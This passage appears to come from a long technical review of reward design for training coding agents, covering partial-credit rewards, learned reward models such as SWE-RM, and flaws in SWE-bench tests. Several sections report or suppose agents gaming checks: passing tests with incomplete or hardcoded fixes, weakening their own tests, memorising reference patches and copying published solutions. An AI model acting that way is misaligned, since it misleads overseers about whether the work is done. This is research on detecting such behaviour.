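How the credit is given also matters. Both the plain pass rate and VeRPO favour programs that pass more tests, but VeRPO gives little credit for easy tests and adds a separate reward for passing every test. Li and colleagues also gave hard tests more weight, but without VeRPO's correction for large sets of easy tests or its separate reward, and this didn't help.

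None of these experiments trained agents to work on whole software projects, and Li and colleagues list this as an open question. An agent can run some tests itself and see which ones fail, so it may be better able to turn a partial fix into a complete one.

### Comparing a patch with the developers' own

If running the tests is too expensive, developers can reward a patch for resembling the one that the project accepted. A simple method from 2025 gives −1 to an answer in the wrong format and otherwise a text similarity between 0 and 1, which a standard Python function computes as

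$$\frac{2 \times \text{number of matching characters}}{\text{total number of characters in both texts}}.$$

Rewarding similarity to the correct code gives partial credit for wording, which can differ greatly from partial credit for behaviour. Suppose the correct line is `return items[:n]`, which returns the first $n$ items of a list. The line `return items[:-n]` leaves out the last $n$ items, but its similarity is 0.97. The line `return list(islice(items, n))` correctly returns the first $n$ items, but its similarity is only 0.58.

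*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a version that compares meaning. A patch gets 1 if it is identical to the reference, 0 if it changes nothing and −1 if the software can't parse it. For any other patch, the reward is the probability that a language model gives to "yes" when asked whether the patch and the reference are equivalent in meaning. This reward depends on a learned judge, so it can be wrong when the judge is.

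The developers chose this reward because running a separate container for every patch had limited earlier projects to about 10,000 training tasks. Training with it raised the share of SWE-bench Verified issues resolved from 39.6% to 43.1% for their 14B model and from 31.6% to 37.2% for their 8B model. Models can therefore learn useful repair skills from a reward without tests, although these gains don't show how much more they would have learned from a test-based reward.

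For contest problems, where running tests is easier, *Nemotron-Cascade* uses the strict binary reward. The developers also tried a reward of −1 for reasoning that switched between languages, but this made the model worse at coding. They think the problem arose in groups where every attempt was either wrong or mixed languages. A wrong answer that stayed in one language then scored above average, so training encouraged it. Any reward that ranks failures by something other than how close they are to success can have the same effect.

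### Keeping the binary reward and changing the starting point

Another way to get more out of training is to leave the reward alone and make successes more or less common. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, aim for a success rate of about 50% in each group. If $k$ of $N$ attempts succeed, the number of pairs with one success and one failure is

$$k(N-k).$$

A group of eight attempts has 7 pairs of one success and one failure if one attempt succeeds, and 16 if four do. A success rate of 50% also minimizes the chance that all the rewards in a group are the same. For groups of eight, that chance is less than 1%, compared with about 34% at a success rate of one in eight.

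Their method reuses parts of the policy's own attempts:

- If one or two of the eight attempts succeed, the software saves a successful one. It repeats the first part of that attempt, and the policy makes eight new attempts from there.
- If six or seven succeed, the software does the same with a failed attempt, so that the policy has to recover from a bad start.
- If three to five succeed, the group is already balanced and needs no replay.

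For a coding agent, the software reruns the saved commands to restore the files and the conversation. Training ignores these repeated steps and updates the policy only on what it does afterwards. Otherwise, a failed attempt could discourage the good opening steps that the software selected. If the success rate of the new attempts drifts from 50%, the software adjusts how many saved commands it reruns.

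With this method, a policy that starts halfway through a successful fix earns a reward only if it finishes the fix. A near-miss earns nothing, so the method avoids the main risk of partial credit.

Zhu and colleagues tested it with coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. Qwen3-14B matched the best score of ordinary training after 170 steps instead of 300, in about 66 hours instead of 133. Its highest score was 29.5%, compared with 27.4% for ordinary training. Qwen3-32B reached about the same level as ordinary training in 173 hours instead of 268. The time savings are large, but the gain in the final score is small. Zhu and colleagues also repeated their measurements on the same trained models, not on separate training runs.

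Replaying openings sped up training partly by helping with hard problems, but much of the saving came from making easy problems harder. In a test on mathematics problems, ordinary training took 211 steps to reach its best training score. Replaying only successful openings reduced this to 186 steps, and replaying failed ones as well reduced it to 110.

However, the method needs at least one success to copy. It discards groups in which all eight attempts fail, which is most groups when successes are rare. For tasks like Sun and colleagues' puzzles, where the model starts with no successes, developers would still need a warm-up with partial credit, related easier tasks or some other source of first successes.

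## Can a learned reward model judge a coding agent's work?

To compute a pass rate, someone has to write good tests and run them on every patch. Some reward models avoid this by estimating from the record of an attempt whether it resolved the issue.

### One question at the end of a long record

The most thoroughly studied of these models is SWE-RM, which Shum and colleagues released in December 2025. Its input is the issue, every command the agent ran, every result and the final patch, followed by a question about whether the assistant resolved the request. The model outputs YES or NO.

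The training labels come from tests. Shum and colleagues had several agents attempt a large number of issues and ran the fail-to-pass tests on each patch. They then trained the model to predict YES for attempts that passed and NO for the rest. As described earlier, the score is the probability of YES relative to NO:

$$r = \frac{p_{\text{YES}}}{p_{\text{YES}} + p_{\text{NO}}}.$$

If the model gives YES a probability of 0.6 and NO a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75.

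A patch that fails one test and a patch that changes nothing are both labeled NO, so any partial credit reflects only the reward model's uncertainty about the outcome. The labels can also be wrong, because incomplete patches sometimes pass. *Veritas* (2026) found that a deliberately incomplete patch received full marks from the tests on 36 of 106 tasks.

### Earlier models

SWE-RM's question-and-answer format comes from the SWE-Gym verifier, which was trained on 2,636 attempts at issues in 11 projects. The R2E-Gym verifier used 3,321 attempts from 10 projects, and an early critic for the OpenHands agent also covered 11 projects. All three could read at most about 32,000 tokens (pieces of words). Researchers used them mainly to choose the best of several finished attempts rather than to train a policy.

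*Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2024) had already described training policies on a learned score for each line of a short program. To label a line, the software kept the program through that line, had the policy complete it up to 20 times and ran the results. The label was +1 if any completion passed all the tests and −1 otherwise. A binary search found the first line after which no completion passed, so the software didn't have to test every line.

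A policy could easily exploit this reward by writing extra lines, so Dai and colleagues divided the reward by the number of lines. The policy could still gain by adding comments, which are easier to write than correct code, so the researchers gave comments a label of 0.

With these fixes, line rewards raised a Qwen model's score on LiveCodeBench from 27.5% to 28.5%. The score reached 29.6% when the reward model was used only to initialise the learner's own estimates of how promising a partial program is. Doing both gave 30.1%.

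### Data, balance and length

Shum and colleagues collected over 400,000 attempts and kept about 100,000 from roughly 170 projects. They tested their reward models on 32 attempts at each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified.

More training data improved calibration. The expected calibration error was 0.481 with 500 examples and 0.067 with 100,000, although it didn't fall steadily in between. Models trained on fewer than 5,000 examples sometimes chose worse patches when they had more attempts to choose from. A broken patch is chosen if it gets the highest score, and each extra attempt is another chance for that to happen.

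The next table shows the effect of changing the ratio of successes to failures in the training data while keeping the total amount fixed. The attempts in this test came from the agent Qwen3-Coder-Max.

| Successes : failures | AUROC | ECE | Best of 32 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 : 1 | 0.755 | 0.121 | 71.0% |
| 1 : 1 | 0.734 | 0.157 | 70.2% |
| 1 : 2 | 0.736 | 0.371 | 69.4% |
| 1 : 4 | 0.742 | 0.299 | 71.8% |
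| 1 : 8 | 0.738 | 0.541 | 70.6% |

The ratio of successes to failures in training had a large effect on calibration but little effect on ranking or selection. Part of the reason is probably that Qwen3-Coder-Max resolves 67% of these issues in a single attempt, or almost exactly two successes for every failure. A model trained on eight failures for every success will score this agent's attempts too low. However, the 2:1 ratio also gave the best calibration for a weaker agent that succeeds 52% of the time, so matching success rates can't be the whole explanation.

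If it is part of the explanation, the scores will be too high for a policy that succeeds less often, for the reason given earlier.

The length limit mattered more for selection. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the reward model could score only 12.5% of attempts, and its choices from 32 attempts succeeded 67.4% of the time, hardly better than a single attempt. With a limit of 256,000, it could score all of them, and its choices succeeded 74.4% of the time. The length limit may help explain why the SWE-Gym verifier did so much worse than SWE-RM at selection. On attempts by the weaker agent, the verifier's AUROC was 0.776, close to SWE-RM's 0.783, but its choices succeeded only 51.2% of the time, compared with 62.0% for SWE-RM.

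### Equally good at selection, but not at training

Before building the final model, Shum and colleagues trained the two smaller-scale versions mentioned earlier, which were about equally good at choosing patches. A policy trained on rewards from version A improved smoothly, but one trained on rewards from version B became unstable and then collapsed.

A ranked attempts better than B (AUROC of 0.764 versus 0.669) and was better calibrated (ECE of 0.077 versus 0.210). B often gave low scores to resolved attempts and high scores to unresolved ones. Shum and colleagues conclude that a reward model used for training needs both good ranking and good calibration.

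B was worse at both, so the comparison can't show which one mattered. The models also learned from different data, though each used 20,000 examples. A's examples had a 2:1 ratio and came from a mix of agents and issue collections. B's had a 1:4 ratio and came from one collection, with no attempts by the agents it would later score.

The ranking may be responsible, because the training algorithm divides by the standard deviation, which cancels some calibration errors, as explained earlier. Other kinds of miscalibration would still matter. Training on the cube of A's scores could test this. Cubing would turn 0.9 into 0.73 and 0.5 into 0.125, which would change the calibration but leave the AUROC the same.

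### Adding the score to the test verdict

For the main training experiment, Shum and colleagues combined SWE-RM's score $r$ with the result of the tests:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + r & \text{if the tests pass,}\\ -0.5 + r & \text{if the agent did not finish,}\\ r & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An attempt that resolves the issue earns a reward between 1 and 2, and one that finishes but fails earns between 0 and 1. Training used a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, 16 attempts per issue, and a variant of GRPO.

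On SWE-bench Verified, the policy reached 54.8% with the combined reward and 51.8% with the tests alone. With SWE-RM's score alone, it improved faster at first but levelled off earlier than with the combined reward. The next table gives the results on four other benchmarks. The first three consist of software issues, and the fourth, Terminal Bench, of command-line tasks.

| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
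|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests only | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| Poorly calibrated model | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

SWE-RM alone did about as well as the tests, even though it never runs the code. The poorly calibrated model did much worse, with half the tests' score on Terminal Bench. It was a third early version, trained on only 5,000 examples, and also had a lower AUROC than SWE-RM, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of calibration either.

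The advantage of the combined reward is less certain. On SWE-bench Verified it is 15 issues out of 500, and Shum and colleagues don't report repeated training runs. The gains of 1.5 to 2.5 points on the other benchmarks make chance a less likely explanation. But the combined reward also penalises unfinished attempts, while the tests-only reward is just the test result, so some of the gain may come from that penalty rather than from SWE-RM.

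The formula also gives near-misses a lot of credit. Suppose that in a group of 16 attempts, two pass and score 1.8 each, one near-miss scores 0.9, and 13 ordinary failures score 0.2 each. The average is 0.44, so training makes the near-miss more likely, whereas a binary reward would make it less likely. With these scores, the near-miss stays above average until seven of the 16 attempts pass. As described earlier, the fixed bonus of 1 may also be too small when successes are rare.

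SWE-RM has an AUROC of 0.768 on attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, so it scores a random failure above a random success about 23% of the time. If the score is the whole reward, each such error within a group gives the failure a higher reward than the success. In the combined reward, the tests already put successes above failures, and the score mainly determines the order among attempts with the same result. AUROC doesn't measure that order, so a model that separates successes from failures perfectly could still rank the failures at random.

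### Ranking failures against each other

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, train directly on comparisons between failed attempts. After a group of attempts at an issue, the policy itself acts as the judge. It is given two failed attempts and the developers' patch, and picks the attempt that made more useful progress. It is shown the agent's actions and their results but not the agent's reasoning, so a confident explanation can't affect the judgment.

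The software turns these comparisons into a number $q$ between −1 and 1 for each failed attempt, with 0 for those close to the average. A passing attempt gets a reward of 1 and a failed one gets $0.15\,q$, so every success is rewarded far more than any failure.

The values of $q$ for the failures in a group always add up to zero. For example, four failures might get 0.15, 0.03, −0.06 and −0.12. The group's average reward therefore equals its success rate, as with a binary reward. A policy that produced only near-misses would average 0, while SWE-RM's combined reward could give it 0.9. But within a group of failures, training still favours the attempts the judge scored higher, and those scores may be wrong.

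On SWE-bench Verified, this method raised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 31.0% to 33.2% after 270 training steps, and from 32.1% to 34.7% after 400. A larger model improved from 34.4% to 35.5%. Random rewards of the same size gave 30.9%, so the content of the comparisons seems to matter. Ranking only the successes gave 32.0%, and ranking both successes and failures gave 33.1%, so most of the benefit came from ranking the failures. These gains are small, and the repeated measurements come from the same trained models, not separate training runs.

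A more cautious approach is to give learned credit only to code that works. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) describes one such method, Posterior-GRPO. This avoids rewarding near-misses, but it doesn't help when every attempt fails.

### How do failed patches score?

The closest thing to a direct measurement comes from Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*. An agent first explores the project and writes a checklist for the issue, with each item weighted from 1 to 3. A language model then reads a patch and marks each item as met or not met. The score is the weighted share of items met:

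$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Most patches that passed the tests scored between 0.85 and 1. Failed patches often scored around 0.4 to 0.5, but their scores varied widely. The AUROC was 0.886, so the scores separated the two groups fairly well.

Failed patches lost marks for missing requirements, changing the wrong parts of the code or causing errors at runtime. They usually kept their marks for "integrity", which covers rules such as not weakening the tests and not making sweeping changes. These rules are reasonable, but a patch can follow them without fixing anything. If integrity items made up a quarter of the total weight, a patch that did nothing could score about 0.25. This is harmless when choosing among patches, since most of them get these marks, but using the score as a reward would give partial credit for something other than progress.

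This measurement groups all failed patches together, so it doesn't show whether a patch that fails a single test scores 0.5 or 0.95. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) gives a reason to expect high scores for some of these near-misses. In that paper, Claude Opus 4.5 compared patches with correct ones without running any code. Some errors remained even when it could read the tests, and in one of the three main types, it noticed a real difference between the patches but wrongly concluded that the difference wouldn't affect the tests. This error is most likely on near-misses, because only a small difference separates them from a correct patch.

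### Scoring the steps

Other projects judge an agent's individual actions. *SWE-Shepherd* (2026) trains a model to predict a score for each step, such as reading a file or editing a line. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) scores the whole process against a list of criteria after the attempt ends. This can rank a failed attempt that came close to the faulty code above one that didn't.

The quality of a coding agent's process is only loosely related to whether it succeeds. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) examined the statements that coding agents make while they work. Of 212 attempts that resolved their issue, 205 contained at least one faulty claim. The two attempts with the most faulty claims, 128 each, succeeded. Agents often correct a mistake later, or the patch doesn't depend on it. Failed attempts contained more faulty claims in total but had only a slightly higher error rate, so a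 reward that penalized every flawed step would penalize a lot of successful work.

*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Yang et al., 2026) avoids this problem by using step scores only to collect training data. At each step, the agent proposes several actions. A language model with access to the developers' patch picks the best one using four criteria, including how much the action would reveal and whether it avoids needless errors. The software keeps a finished attempt only if it passes the tests. The agent then learns to imitate 500 of these attempts.

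The 36-billion-parameter model resolved 28.0% of issues before training. It reached 36.6% when the software kept only successful attempts, and 42.6% when the judge also chose each step from five options. The judge doesn't have to be better at the task than the agent. In a second experiment, the agent started at 48% and the judge could resolve only 43% of the issues itself, but training with the judge still raised the agent to 50.6%, compared with 46.8% without it. Failed attempts never enter the training data, even near-misses whose steps the judge rated highly.

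Developers can also measure the value of a step without a learned model. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) tries alternative actions in the real environment, continues the attempt from each one to the end, and runs the tests.

### Learning from what users keep

All of these models depend on tests or a reference solution at some point in training, but most real requests to coding agents include neither. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses records of people working with the OpenHands agent. Its main label is code survival, the share of the agent's lines that remain in the final version the project accepts.

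Only about 4% of the roughly 152,000 recorded pieces of work had this label. To learn from the rest, Wang and colleagues had a language model check each one for 24 behaviours, such as too little testing or a user asking for a correction. They trained a small critic to predict both these behaviours and survival.

A critic trained only on benchmark attempts was no better than chance at predicting survival, with an AUROC of 0.45. A critic trained on user records reached 0.69. On 148 SWE-bench issues where some of eight attempts had passed and others had failed, choosing an attempt at random gave a working patch 57.9% of the time. Choosing with the benchmark-trained critic gave one 45.6% of the time, compared with 73.8% for the user-trained critic.

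This result doesn't prove that test labels are bad training data. The benchmark-trained critic learned from just 4,238 attempts, which is within the range where Shum and colleagues also saw selection get worse. The result does show again that AUROC can be a poor guide to selection. The best critic had an AUROC of 0.62 on these issues, and so did another version that chose a working patch only 45.6% of the time.

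Wang and colleagues used their critic to choose examples for a coding model to imitate, but not as a reward for reinforcement learning. The model resolved 46.6% of SWE-bench Verified issues before this training, 46.2% after training on random examples, and 47.8% after training on the critic's choices, which is six more issues than before training. It resolved 50.4% after training on examples whose code had fully survived, so choosing examples with the critic worked less well than choosing them by the outcome the critic had learned to predict.

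## How often does passing the tests mean the work is done?

SWE-RM and most other reward models for coding agents learn from test results, and the binary and pass-rate rewards come directly from those results. All of them depend on the quality of the tests, which can accept a patch that doesn't fix the issue or reject one that does.

### What a reward model learns from test verdicts

Suppose a reward model is perfectly calibrated to the tests, so that 90% of the patches it scores 0.9 pass. Suppose also that 20% of passing patches are wrong and 5% of failing patches are right, whatever their score. Among patches that score 0.9, the share that really fix the issue is then

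$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.725.$$

More training data can't close the gap between passing the tests and being right, because the errors are in the labels. The usual measurements don't reveal the gap either. For example, Shum and colleagues' expected calibration error compares scores only with test verdicts.

When a wrong patch passes the tests, training makes the policy more likely to produce it, just as it would with a correct patch. An incomplete fix usually takes less work than a complete one, so the policy may find it first and then get no additional reward for completing the fix.

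When a correct patch fails the tests, training discourages it. Suppose three of 16 attempts fix an issue, but only one of them happens to use the function name that the tests call. GRPO then reinforces that attempt and discourages the other two as much as the 13 broken patches. Over many such tasks, the policy learns to guess or remember what the developers wrote.

### How much wrong work passes?

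The answer depends on how thoroughly researchers check the work. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an early manual analysis of 251 patches from one GPT-4 agent, which found that 12.75% passed the tests but were wrong.

*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) discusses PatchDiff, a study of 877 patches from three systems that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. When the researchers ran all the project developers' available tests, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed. They also generated tests to find differences between each patch and the reference patch, the fix the developers accepted. These tests flagged 260 patches, 215 of which the developers' tests had not caught. But a patch can differ from the reference without being wrong. In a manual check of 77 patches, 22 were wrong, 4 were right and 51 remained uncertain.

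*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tried to strengthen the tests for all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Its software has a language model write extra tests, including some for lines that the reference patch affects but the existing tests never run. It then creates "mutants", versions of the reference patch with a subtle error that still pass the existing tests. For each mutant that the new tests miss, it writes another test to catch it.

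Of 11,041 patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents that had passed the original tests, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the new ones. The top agent's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. Among 100 rejected patches examined by hand, 47 had faulty logic and 35 were incomplete fixes that covered the main case but missed others.

If the new verdicts are right, the top agent's work was wrong on 37.8% of issues, and the original tests accepted wrong work on 16.6% of all issues. The tests therefore accepted about 44% of the wrong work (their false positive rate), even though only a fifth of the patches that passed were wrong.

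Some of the new verdicts are open to dispute. One Django issue requested a change to how the software passes a database password to another program. The reference patch also converts the password to text, and 25 agent patches that left this out failed the new tests. Those patches would break if someone supplied a number as the password, but it is debatable whether the request covered that case. Yu, Cao and colleagues also found that their new tests for 53 issues required details specific to the reference patch, and they corrected these tests by hand. Without those 53 issues, the new tests reject 1,683 patches, or 15.2%.

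An earlier attempt to add tests, *UTBoost* (2025), strengthened the tests for only 10 issues and rejected about 1% of the same patches. It also found that the benchmark's software misread some test logs, for example by treating a line of description as the name of a test. Because of such errors, the benchmark had recorded 79 wrong patches as passing in SWE-bench Verified and 64 in a smaller version, SWE-bench Lite.

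A test tries particular inputs, while a mathematical proof can cover all of them. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) gives each of the 500 issues a formal specification, a precise statement of what the new code must do. For a bug that cut off part of a plot, the specification requires the plot's boundaries to contain every point and touch the outermost ones. About a quarter of the Claude Opus 4.8 patches that passed every hidden test violated their specification for at least one input. The specifications are partly based on the reference patches, so some of these violations may again be harmless differences from them.

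When the model received the correct specification, it resolved 95.1% of issues, up from 85.0%. Writing its own specification didn't help. Only 56% of those specifications passed an audit, and the others usually failed because they covered only part of the required behaviour, as tests often do.

### Lucky passes

Some researchers examine how an agent reached a passing patch as well as the patch itself. *AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,136 passing attempts by eight models at 47 issues from SWE-bench Verified. For each issue, the software merges the steps of several passing attempts into a map of known routes to a solution, then compares each attempt with a map built from other attempts. An attempt scores well if it covers the known steps and moves from exploring to editing to testing without much backtracking.

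They call the 122 attempts (10.7%) with the lowest scores "lucky passes" and divide them into five types:

| Type of lucky pass | Attempts |
|---|---:|
| Repeated trial and error | 42 |
| Incomplete fix | 41 |
| Quick edit without any testing | 19 |
| Unusual but valid approach | 15 |
| Very long, unfocused exploration | 5 |

Sahoo and colleagues describe the incomplete fixes as partial solutions that pass because the tests don't cover the rest. These fixes make up a third of the lucky passes and 3.6% of all passing attempts. But the software assigned the types from the record of each attempt, and nobody checked the patches by hand. An attempt that shares few steps with the known routes may still have produced a complete fix. The software may also have missed some incomplete fixes, because the known routes come from passing attempts, some of which may themselves be incomplete.

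For an issue in the Python library `requests`, the descriptions of two passing attempts include no edit to the project's source code. A patch that changes nothing should fail the fail-to-pass tests, so either the records are missing an edit or the verdicts are wrong. That issue accounts for 16 of the 122 lucky passes.

Lucky passes ranged from 0.5% of passing attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. A binary reward would treat them all the same as the best attempts. That may be acceptable for passes reached by trial and error, since the work still gets done, but rewarding incomplete fixes teaches the policy to stop early.

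### Right work that the tests reject

OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers remove issues with unfair tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many unfair tests remained. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 issues that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. The engineers found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of these issues.

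In 35.5% of the audited issues, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one task was to make a tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct solution with a different function name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the issue. One set of tests covered three bugs in a mathematical function, but the agent received a description of only one.

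These percentages apply to issues that a strong model found hard, so they would be lower for the whole benchmark. Even if every other issue were sound, about 82 of the 500, or 16%, would be flawed.

OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 issues that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue didn't explicitly specify. The model's reasoning showed that it had memorised the parameter from Django's release notes. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the reference patches or issue descriptions from memory. Unfair tests therefore favour models that were trained on the answer, and using them as a training reward would encourage the same kind of recall.

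OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has larger tasks. Later in 2026, its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation. Of the 731 public tasks, reviewers working with AI agents judged 200 to be broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. Many tests were too strict, but others were too weak. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers most often chose weak tests as the main problem, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable because they were ambiguous or their tests were too narrow.

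A single test can be both too strict and too weak. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) describes a test for a bug in which a server couldn't start if its settings listed more than one network address. The test did not check the order of the addresses, although the official tests do. It also required an error message for an empty list, although neither the issue nor the official tests do. It rejected 66.2% of the incorrect patches but accepted only 49.1% of the correct ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.58.

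*Decided or Open?* (2026) suggests a way to estimate how often a test setup rejects correct work. Language models often reproduce the developers' fix exactly, and such a copy should pass. Searching existing records for exact copies that failed therefore gives an estimate without running anything.

### Would the project's maintainers accept the patch?

A patch can fix an issue and still be unusable. In August 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared test results with manual review on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff reviewed 15 attempts in detail and judged that none was ready to be merged into the project.

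Only four of the 15 patches had passed the tests. One of the four still had incorrect core functionality, all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. Most of the work was done, though, as the staff estimated that fixing a passing patch would take 26 minutes on average, compared with the 1.3 hours per task that the original developers had needed.

A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), had four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 AI patches without being told who or what had written them. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change.) The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a rate of 34% would give an adjusted score of 50%.

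Even with this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than the benchmark scores. Part of the gap reflects style and project standards rather than failure to fix the issue, but maintainers also rejected some patches because they didn't solve the problem or broke other code.

The results also show that a test score can rise without much more usable work. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, many patches went from failing the tests to passing them with inadequate code quality, and the share that maintainers would merge barely changed.

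The agents had one try and couldn't respond to reviewers as a human developer would, so METR doesn't conclude that the models are incapable of better work. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better. METR also asked maintainers to review 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the tests. The tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue. This is compatible with OpenAI's much higher figure, because OpenAI looked only at issues that a strong model often failed, where unfair tests should be most common.

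Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, tried to measure some of what maintainers look for. They used past code reviews to collect 1,787 design constraints that apply to 495 issues. A typical constraint is that certain functions should pass an error to the code that called them instead of handling it. A language model then judged whether each patch met its constraints.

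Fewer than half of the resolved issues had patches that met every constraint. The association between passing the tests and meeting the constraints was negligible, with a Cramér's V of at most 0.11 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). If this holds during training, a policy that learns to pass more tests won't necessarily follow a project's design better. Telling agents about the constraints lowered the violation rate by at most 6.35 percentage points, and it stayed above 30%. These figures depend on the language model's judgments, some of which may be wrong.

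Some design constraints prevent real bugs. In one Django issue, a query returned duplicate results. Django's developers accepted a simple fix that passed every test, then withdrew it because it didn't work properly with PostgreSQL. Years later, an agent using Gemini 3 Pro proposed the same fix, which passed the benchmark's tests.

### When agents write their own tests

If a project has no suitable tests, an agent can write some. In *TDD-Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote tests for a missing function, then wrote the function, and then revised both for up to ten rounds. The project's own tests, which the agents never saw, determined whether the result was correct.

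On 455 functions from eight projects, this method solved 78.2% with GPT-5-mini, 90.8% with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 59.3% with a Qwen model, more than any other method in the comparison. In most of the failures, the function passed the agent's tests but failed the project's. An agent that misunderstands the task can build the same misunderstanding into both the code and the tests, and further rounds don't help because the code already passes those tests.

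Some of the agents' tests were valid but too weak to catch the error, and others were wrong and would have rejected the correct function. Even so, the tests helped the agents while they worked. All three models did worse when they couldn't revise their tests.

Using such tests as a reward would be riskier, because a policy rewarded for passing its own tests could earn more reward by making them easier. The agents in this experiment gained nothing by writing weak tests.

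Good tests from another source can also miss errors. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026), models wrote code with access to some of the functional and security tests. Depending on the method, 5.6% to 18.8% of the programs that passed all the visible tests failed the hidden ones.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

Most of the errors so far could come from a genuine but incomplete attempt. A policy can also learn to pass the tests without attempting the general task. Suppose a function should convert any Roman numeral to a number, but the tests check only IV, XII and XC. A program that contains just those three answers passes and receives a binary reward of 1.

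Hiding the tests makes this much harder. METR found no cases of it in its 2025 study, where the agent couldn't see the tests. But in several attempts the agent found the developers' published solution, and METR excluded those attempts from its results. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied existing solutions. Neither account gives a rate that would apply to training.

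In training, tests that the policy can't read still influence it through the reward. Over hundreds of attempts at the same issue, the policy can gradually learn what those tests accept, including incorrect solutions. A low rate of such solutions in a benchmark, where an agent may get only one try, is therefore weak evidence about what would happen after long training on the same tests.

Yu, Cao and colleagues suggest that rewarding agents for passing tests during training encourages shallow fixes. Their findings are consistent with this, but they didn't compare models trained with and without such rewards, and people often write incomplete fixes too.

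### The case for tests

Tests take few resources to run, and anyone can rerun them and usually get the same verdict. Human judgment is less consistent. METR's maintainers, for example, rejected about a third of the human patches that their projects had already merged. A failed test also identifies a specific input and wrong result, which is harder to dispute than a reviewer's opinion or a model's score.

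Tests are also much more reliable for short, well-defined problems. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) checked 216 model-repaired programs for programming-contest problems by submitting them to the contest site's official judge, which has a fuller set of hidden tests. The sample included only repairs that passed the available tests but differed from the reference solution, since a repair that matched it couldn't be wrong. The judge rejected only four (1.85%). Contest problems state exactly what the output should be, which software issues often don't.

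Imperfect tests can still be a useful reward. Even if the original SWE-bench tests accepted a random 44% of wrong patches, a policy that fixed more issues would earn more reward, as long as the tests also accepted nearly all correct patches. But incomplete fixes pass more often than obviously broken ones, so better tests help mainly by removing credit for particular kinds of mistake.

Strengthening tests is becoming affordable. Yu, Cao and colleagues spent about $5 for each issue whose tests they improved, compared with $80 for UTBoost. Their method needs a reference patch, and people had to find and correct the tests that had become too strict. They propose using the stronger tests as a training reward but haven't tried it.

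## What should be checked before and during training?

A reward model that is accurate enough to sort recordings may still be unsafe to train on. According to *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways to judge robot behaviour, a model's errors tend to average out when the model only sorts attempts made without access to its scores. But training searches for high scores, so one rare kind of overrated attempt can be enough to make the reward unusable. The survey found that measurements of this problem are largely undeveloped in robotics, so much of the advice for robots rests on reasoning or on experiments with language models.

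### Score the initial policy's attempts

The best-tested check before training comes from Luo and colleagues. It has four steps:

1. Run the initial policy once on a set of test scenes.
2. Use the true check to label each attempt as a success, a near-miss or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward that training will use.
4. Compare the near-misses' average score with that of the attempts they compete with. If the near-misses score higher, expect training to produce more of them.

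As explained earlier, wrong-drawer failures compete with all other attempts, while wrong stacks compete mainly with correct ones.

The table shows all nine studies. The near-misses are wrong-object failures, and the last column shows how much more their rate rose, in percentage points, with the learned reward than with a reward from the simulator. "Objects put back" is the repair described earlier, which hides the movement of objects that the instruction doesn't name.

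| Task and reward | Near-misses' score | Competitors' score | Warning | Extra near-misses |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Yes | +9.2 |
| Drawer, Robometer, second initial policy | 0.70 | 0.34 | Yes | +5.3 |
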